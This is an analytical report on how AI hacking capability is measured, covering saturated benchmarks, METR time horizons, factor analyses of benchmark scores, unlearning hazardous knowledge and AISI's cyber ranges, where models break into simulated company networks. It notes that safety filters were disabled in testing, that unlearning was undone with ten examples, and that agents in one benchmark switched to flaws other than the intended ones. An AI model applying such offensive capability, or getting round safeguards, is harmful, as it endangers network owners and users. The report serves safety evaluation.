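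The identical Cybench scores hid a real difference between the two models. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws in real software, the same newsletter gives 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which still leaves a gap of 9 points.

Whether a model saturates a test also depends on the harness. In Dreadnode's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, passed only 20 of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges when told not to look up solutions.

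At about the same time, AISI's own hacking tasks became too easy to measure further progress, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

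AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. Even with the limit, the longest tasks were no longer difficult for the two best models.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR had the same problem with software tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR added the result to its website on 8 May, along with a warning about measurements above 16 hours.

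If a test has five tasks of a given length, passing one more raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. The lengths are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

METR released that version of the suite in January to try to measure more capable models. It had increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Less than ten weeks later, METR was testing a model that the new suite could barely measure.

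In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone who appears to work at METR concedes that there are too few long tasks. They argue that differences between models are still generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and all the models attempt the same ones. This is a good argument when models fail different numbers of long tasks, but it doesn't help once two models pass nearly all of them.

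### Harder tasks

The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, but this shifts the range of ability a test can measure without necessarily widening it. CyScenarioBench, built by Irregular, requires models to complete whole attack scenarios. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, which leave plenty of room to measure further gains. But Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, so testers would need an easier test to compare those two.

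Hard tasks are also more likely to be impossible. To pass a task in ExploitGym, an agent must use a security flaw to run its own code, but the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this in the default setting. The highest possible score is therefore about 65%, and a model that scored 60% would already be close to it. Someone who thought the maximum was 100% would conclude that the test would stay useful for years.

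Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because it means paying experts to spend days on each one. METR's November 2026 update also covered tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of them, scoring philosophical arguments. Scores on tasks like these can still rise a long way, but people have to mark them, which brings back all the difficulties of grading. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

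### Problems nobody has solved

Models can also be tested on unsolved problems, whose answers can't have leaked, and nobody has to guess how far above human experts the ceiling should be. In hacking, the natural version is to have models look for unknown flaws in real software. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the flaws companies had found. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

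That may reflect a large jump in ability, but it may also reflect more spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to give an older model the same budget and the same code.

Testers would also need code that nobody had searched. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several other AI tools on the code, so the low count may reflect how thoroughly those tools had searched rather than how good Mythos Preview is. Each unsolved problem can be used properly only once, so testers can't give the next model the same test under the same conditions.

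### Cost in place of success

If two models always pass a task, their success rates can't distinguish them, but their costs may differ greatly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 ($15.17) and GLM-5.2 ($6.12) was much smaller.

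This gets useful information from tasks that would otherwise be retired. It also matters for security, because an attacker with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model against many more targets. However, companies set prices for commercial reasons and can change them at any time. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, although it had run the open models through other providers. Counting tokens or working time would avoid some of these problems, but a token doesn't represent the same amount of computing in a large model as in a small one.

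Cost also can't replace success as a measure of the best models, because the comparison covers only tasks that both models can do easily. A model that does those tasks cheaply may be unable to do harder ones, no matter how much is spent.

### Joining many tests on one scale

Individual benchmarks come and go, but they can overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses those overlaps to put models on one scale, and Epoch AI says that it combines 41 benchmarks. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is similar to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic curve:

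score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. A computer estimates all of these together from every available score.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. With α set to 1, B is 2 units more capable than A. On a newer benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. The old benchmark alone would be a poor way to compare B and C, because C's expected score on it is 98%.

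Epoch AI points out that a benchmark is likely to saturate quickly if its score rises steeply with capability. A benchmark with a more gradual rise separates models over a wider range. The capability scale is arbitrary and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. GPT-5 mini, at about 142 on this scale, scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

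Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models had looked almost equal in April. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because many of the benchmarks then in use were nearly saturated, and partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitGym showed the gap. Combining benchmarks didn't extract more information from the saturated ones, so the index will continue to need new, hard ones.

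The method has several weaknesses:

- **It needs to know the real ceiling.** Epoch AI estimates that 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague and sets its maximum at 95%, but suspects that even this is too high. Under the formula, with α at 1, a score of 83% puts a model 1.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the maximum is 100%, 1.9 if it is 95% and 3.7 if it is 85%. Near the ceiling, a guess about faulty tasks can matter more than the model's results.
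- **It needs enough overlap.** Anthropic has its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, says that too few results connect these to the public data for the two sets of scores to be comparable.
- **It assumes one kind of ability.** Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty fits both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities instead, at the price of a more complicated answer to the question of which model is better.
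- **Its units may not be equal.** *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can put models in order but can't show how much better one is than another. A small step in score could be a giant leap in capability, or the reverse.

The objection about units is the most serious for anyone using the index to measure the speed of progress. Distances on its scale depend on assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. Someone could stretch one part of the scale, bend the curves to match and fit the same scores equally well. The bend that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is of this kind. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore better supported than any estimate of its size.

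### Weaker and cheaper models

A test that is too easy for the best models may still suit others. The 22 models Dreadnode tested passed an average of about 42% of their Cybench challenges, months after Anthropic had said the benchmark was uninformative about the most capable models.

AISI used its old hacking tasks in this way to measure how far open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) trail the leading closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

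Defenders can use such figures to estimate how long they have before attackers can run a model with a given level of skill on their own computers, where no company can monitor or block them. The saturated tasks are good enough for this because they can show when a second model reaches a level the first has already passed. They can't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, since nobody knows how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

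A very high score is also still useful in a safety assessment, because nobody can then use that test to argue that the model is incapable. The open models did not reach the top score on AISI's longer simulated attack, and their results there were less impressive. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges to test on, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

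## Does a specialised test measure the specialism or general ability?

Models that do well at hacking tend to do well at biology and mathematics too. Epoch AI relies on this when it combines 41 benchmarks into one index. But if a mathematics score already predicts how well a model will hack, a hacking test adds little. Treating its score as a measure of hacking specifically requires discriminant evidence, which would show that scores on hacking tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities.

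### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take two hacking tests, a biology test and a mathematics test, with these invented scores:

| Model | Capturing flags | Security audits | Biology | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 14 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| B | 42 | 44 | 26 | 28 | 35 |
| C | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| D | 56 | 58 | 72 | 74 | 65 |
| E | 86 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 80 |

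Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the pattern in the scores. The main factor here is each model's average score. Using that average as the guess for every test the model took would account for about 93% of the variance (the spread in the scores).

A second factor, skill at hacking relative to everything else, accounts for most of the remaining 7%. Model B is 7 and 9 points above its average on the hacking tests and 9 and 7 points below it on the others, while D has the opposite pattern. This small factor can still matter when judging a single model. B averages 43% on hacking and 27% on the other two tests, so anyone who judged it by its biology and mathematics scores would badly underestimate its hacking ability.

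In general, the method treats each score as

score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + error

where each *f* is one of the model's hidden abilities and each *L*, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The error term covers anything peculiar to the one test. Principal component analysis is a close relative that leaves out the error term.

### One large factor and a little left over

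Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to an earlier version of the index's data, which covered 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive. The second is on the border of statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

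In other studies, a single factor accounts for even more of the variance. The figure is 65.6% in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also finds that up to three factors stand out from chance. It is 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. It reaches 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but that analysis has only 19 models and five benchmarks, none of which tests hacking, so a separate hacking factor could not have appeared.

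The choice of models and tests probably explains much of the disagreement. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) among 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise partly because the sets of tests aren't diverse enough. Correlations between individual pairs of tests can also be unreliable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard knowledge test, and takes this to mean that the two skills are nearly independent. But it accepts pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, and if this pair had only five, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.87 to 0.89.

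Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation between their rankings of models is 0.79 when both benchmarks are in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they are in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give these figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.) Discriminant evidence requires a higher correlation within categories than between them, which is the case here, but the gap of 0.11 is small.

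Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Suppose every score is the sum of general ability and a test-specific part with a standard deviation of 8 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across the models, two tests will correlate at 0.86. Among models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 5 points, they will correlate at only 0.28. People choosing between this year's leading models are comparing models of similar strength, so they may learn much more from a specialised test than the published correlations suggest.

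### Is the general factor just size?

Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do better at most things, but an ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Psychologists don't have this problem because people have no design setting that affects their results on every exam.

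Computer scientists usually use scaling laws, which predict a model's score from its size or the amount of computing used to train it. In one variant, Ruan and colleagues replaced size with the principal components of the model's benchmark scores. But principal components have no error term, so the method counts every quirk of a test, such as an odd answer format, as part of the model's ability. Kearns expected this to make the method's predictions worse on new tests.

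Kearns' "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches. Size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores:

ability = *w* × log(size) + residual

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

The residual lets two models of the same size differ in ability. Kearns transforms the scores so that each follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing.

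Kearns used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for open models. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The structured model found three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and reasoning in several steps.

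This result supports Kearns' argument less strongly than it appears to, because the S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of size, must have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. One of the structured model's factors also correlates with size more strongly than the old dominant factor did (an R² of 0.55, compared with 0.47).

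A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size alone would predict. Most of the correlation therefore remains among models of the same size. Better data, longer training or general ability could explain it.

Kearns also tested the structured model's predictions by hiding one task at a time and estimating each AI model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the scores of the weakest 80% of AI models on the hidden task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. By Kearns' own test, the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). That test doesn't account for both methods predicting the same tasks, but a paired test on the published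 errors isn't significant either (*p* ≈ 0.18). One task accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

### Two hacking tests and a programming test

BIG-Bench Hard has no hacking tasks. CAISI published more relevant results when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It lists seven models' scores on two hacking tests (Cybench and CVE-Bench), on SWE-bench Verified and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The scores correlate as follows:

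| | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.80 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.27 |

CVE-Bench scores agree slightly better with software repair scores than with scores on Cybench, the other hacking test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 score almost the same on CVE-Bench (65.6% and 66.7%) but very differently on Cybench (73.5% and 46.9%). These figures don't show that the hacking tests measure an ability distinct from programming.

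The lower correlations with MMLU-Pro suggest that hacking scores don't simply measure general knowledge. However, all seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, and such a narrow range could itself lower the correlations. With only seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97, so the order of the correlations in the table could easily be due to chance.

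A hacking test that depends heavily on programming can still be valid, since real hacking depends on programming too. But the score isn't evidence of a separate hacking skill that a developer could remove without harming the model's programming ability.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

A shared format can make scores on tests of unrelated subjects correlate. Every task in Kearns' data was multiple choice. Hacking and software-repair tests both require an agent to use a command line and follow a long plan, and an agent that can't will fail both, whatever it knows about security. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each trait by more than one method. If scores on multiple-choice questions about hacking correlate more strongly with scores on multiple-choice questions about biology than with scores on practical hacking exercises, the shared format is probably the reason.

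Training practice can have the same effect. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately but do so for all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the company's newest model on hundreds of domains at once and reports consistent gains in every one. A factor analysis of the results would show a strong general factor even if training on each domain had improved performance only in that domain.

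Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence of a contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, may be another example. According to CAISI, it reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on another model's outputs) may explain the weakness.

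Why general and specialised scores correlate matters to a regulator. If hacking ability depends on general ability, a high general score would be adequate warning of it. If the two correlate only because developers train for both, a developer could add or leave out hacking without much change in the general score. More correlations won't settle which explanation is right. It would help more to change the training in one domain and see which scores change.

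### Removing the hacking data

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The company planned to let anyone download the model, and said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

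Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

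- **Kimi K3:** 33.3%
- **K3.1 Pro, as released:** 81%
- **K3.1 Pro, without the cuts:** 90.5%
- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model:** 85.7%

Removing the security material reduced the 57-point gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This slightly understates the effect because points are harder to gain near the maximum score. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, the loss is about a quarter of the gain, so most of the improvement came without the security material.

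The effect of the cuts is also uncertain. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 19 and 17, and two equally good models would differ by at least two tasks about two-thirds of the time. The improvement over Kimi K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is much too large to explain by chance.

Showing that Moonshot had removed hacking skill in particular would also require both versions' scores on ordinary coding. If those fell as much as the hacking scores, the cuts may simply have made the model slightly worse overall. Maier gives no coding score for the uncut version. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so it is still strong at coding, but it might have been stronger without the cuts. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already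 learned.

Outside testing also suggests the cuts had a limited effect. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the released model matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Factual knowledge seems easier to separate from general ability, at least in principle. In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material close to hazardous knowledge, which makes them safer to publish than questions on the hazardous knowledge itself. The same paper introduced an "unlearning" method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

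The method lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64% to 31%, and its cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 58% to 57%. If the model guesses among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of biology questions it could answer from knowledge fell from about 52% to 8%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation can provide that the specialised tests measure something distinct from general ability, because the researchers lowered the specialised scores while leaving the general score almost unchanged.

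A low WMDP score after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered most of the hazardous capabilities by training an unlearned model on ten unrelated examples. The unlearning apparently hid the knowledge more than it erased it. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it this way.

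Even a model that had really lost the facts might still have practical skill. An agent with a search engine can look up what it doesn't remember, and writing a working exploit takes programming and persistence as well as recall. Conversely, a model that passes a multiple-choice test on virology may be no help with a failed experiment. To show that unlearning has removed a dangerous skill, a developer therefore needs a practical test. The model should have web access, and the testers should first try to train the missing knowledge back in.

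## How close do hacking tests come to real attacks?

Practical hacking tests range from short puzzles to simulated break-ins that take an agent many hours. The table lists the main types of hacking test roughly from least to most realistic, starting with multiple-choice questions, which aren't practical tests.

| Test | What counts as success | Part of an attack it covers | What it leaves out | Score |
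|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (WMDP) | Choosing the right answer | Background knowledge | Using that knowledge | 44% (Zephyr-7B, 2024) |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (Cybench) | Submitting the hidden string | One skill at a time, on a small target | Linking many steps together | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | An input that triggers the flaw | Confirming that a flaw is real | Finding the flaw unaided, or gaining anything from it | 83% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
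| Writing exploits (ExploitGym) | Running code without permission | Turning a flaw into a way in | Reaching the target, and everything after the break-in | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cyber ranges (Zero Energy) | Reaching a goal deep inside a network | A long attack across many machines | Usually defenders and real users | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The 44% is an old score from a small model, so it doesn't show how well the leading models would do. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to ranges as models improved.

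More realistic tests aren't always harder. TechInformed reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but failed all 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, to run its own code. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. Well-known methods may be enough to break into a weakly defended network, but attacking a modern browser takes deep technical skill.

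According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. A tester who wants to know whether a model could carry out a whole attack therefore needs more than one type of test.

### Cybench and the fastest human team

Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) describes 40 tasks taken from professional-level competitions, though some later studies use slightly fewer. Its builders wanted recent tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Many were too hard for the models of the time, so the builders also divided tasks into subtasks, the intermediate steps towards the flag.

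The Cybench leaderboard reports how many tasks a model solves alone, how many it solves when guided through the subtasks, and what share of the subtasks it completes. If a model does much better with guidance, it can probably carry out the steps but not plan them. The subtask score gives every task equal weight, so a model that completes 3 of 4 subtasks on one task and none of 10 on another scores 37.5%, although it completed 21% of the subtasks.

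Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve it in the original competition. In 2024, the best models working without guidance solved tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes. The hardest task had a first solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes, 136 times as long.

This is a clever way to get a human baseline. The competitions had already recorded the times, so nobody had to hire experts, and the teams wanted to win. But the fastest team's time isn't a typical time, and it depends on how many teams entered. Suppose a typical team needs two hours for a challenge, and teams' times commonly differ from that by a factor of two in either direction. With 100 teams, the fastest would take about 21 minutes. With 1,000 teams, it would take about 13, although the challenge is the same. (This assumes that the times follow a lognormal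 distribution.)

First solve times are also recorded for teams, so 11 minutes might represent an hour of combined work. A team may leave a challenge until late in the contest, which would make it look harder than it is. First solve times are therefore not directly comparable with METR's time horizons, which come from timing individual professionals.

The leaderboard also lists the hardest task each model has solved, measured by first solve time. That figure can depend on a single success, so one lucky attempt or memorised flag could raise it from minutes to hours. METR's 50% horizon uses failures as well as successes, so a single success distorts it less easily.

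AISI has 95 narrow hacking tasks of its own, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover much the same skills as Cybench, plus research into software vulnerabilities. Harder tasks of this type can distinguish between models for longer, but the agent still works on one small problem that somebody designed to have a solution.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

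CyberGym uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects instead of invented puzzles. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Defenders also do this to confirm that a reported flaw is real. For an attacker it is an early step, because after making a program crash they still have to find a way to take control of it. The description also tells the agent what to look for, so Mythos Preview's score of 83% doesn't mean it would have found 83% of the flaws unaided.

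In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code without permission, and it must use the intended flaw rather than an easier one or a published attack. A second AI agent reads the record to check which flaw or attack it used.

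The second part lowers scores substantially. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for only 157 tasks, or 17.5% of the total. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and got credit for 120. Wang and colleagues read some of the attempts that captured a flag without getting credit, and found that agents had often noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. In rarer cases, an agent decided the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another.

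The stricter count is better for judging how serious a particular flaw is. The number of flags is a better measure of danger, because a real attacker would accept any way in, though some flags may have come from published attacks. Mythos Preview leads by 16 tasks when counting flags, compared with 37 on the stricter count.

The marking seems accurate. Two people checked 58 successful attempts, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and both of its mistakes gave credit for attacks on the wrong flaw. Only the Claude-based judge marked Mythos Preview's attempts. If it wrongly accepted such attacks at the same rate in those attempts (2 of 28), about five of the 157 passes would be mistakes, which wouldn't change the ranking of the two models.

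A more important limitation is that the main test ran with several standard defences off. Wang and colleagues turned them on and had each model retry the tasks it had passed. Mythos Preview passed 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 passed 21 of its 120. The other five models passed three between them. Some of this drop is probably chance, because an agent retrying a task once will sometimes fail even with the defences off. Still, the defences evidently stopped most of the attacks.

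The test also ran without the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on and no special prompting, GPT-5.5 solved nothing, so the 120 is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

Scores have since risen. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, reports a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with Mythos Preview's 17.5% is approximate because OpenAI may have used different limits. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case the highest achievable score is below 100% and GPT-6 Astra is closer to it than 42.4% suggests.

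Scores on ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits, depend heavily on which flaws it uses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the test, but noze reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder.

### The Last Ones

An exploit may get an attacker into one machine when the data they want is on another. AISI built its 32-step range, The Last Ones, to test whether an agent can get from one to the other. According to The Decoder, the range simulates a company network with around 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without login details and must explore the network, find weaknesses, steal login details and move between machines to reach a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues write that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones,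 which testers use to record partial progress.

AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. It finished the attack in three of them, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

Long attacks are hard partly because an agent can fail at any of many steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each step, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 72% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows that a modest improvement at each step can produce a sudden jump in the number of complete attacks. Under the same assumptions, Mythos Preview's later improvement from 3 to 6 successes out of 10 would require its success rate per step to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

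AISI deliberately built an attack route into The Last Ones, which guarantees that the task has a solution and gives testers a list of steps to count. The route also makes the network an unusually good target, because there is a weakness at every stage, whereas a real network may have no way through.

Real attacks do sometimes involve chains like this. AISI describes a real misconfiguration through which an ordinary user of a computing system could reach other users' data by combining five independent steps. One leading model found the route for less than £150. AISI compares the skills involved to those its ranges test. This is some evidence that the ranges' content is relevant, but it is a single case and a much shorter chain.

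### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this range, unlike The Last Ones, has strong security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

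*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separately managed sections for corporate work, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run protective software. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers. AISI gave it that goal and no other guidance.

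| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The "five hours" in Constantin's title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

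AISI says the two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This makes it unlikely that they were just repeating a familiar sequence of steps. The head of AISI said it had expected the range to last much longer.

Even so, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways:

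- **Safeguards:** AISI had disabled the models' protections against misuse, so the results don't apply to the public versions.
- **Defenders:** Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched for attacks or responded to them.
- **Settings:** A group of Windows security features was off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines.
- **Updates:** The software's security updates dated from before September 2026.
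- **Starting position:** A mistake in the router's settings gave the agents a foothold inside the network that AISI hadn't intended. From their starting machine, they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

The unintended foothold weakens the claim that the models could get into such a network from outside, and it means AISI can't use these runs to measure how well they would have dealt with the outer defences. Real networks contain mistakes too, though, and finding one is part of an attacker's job. The rest of the attack was still not trivial, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same mistake in place.

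Other differences may have made the attack harder than usual. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large organisation. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, but it's hard to say whether this made the attack easier or harder. A better harness, a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' performance. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

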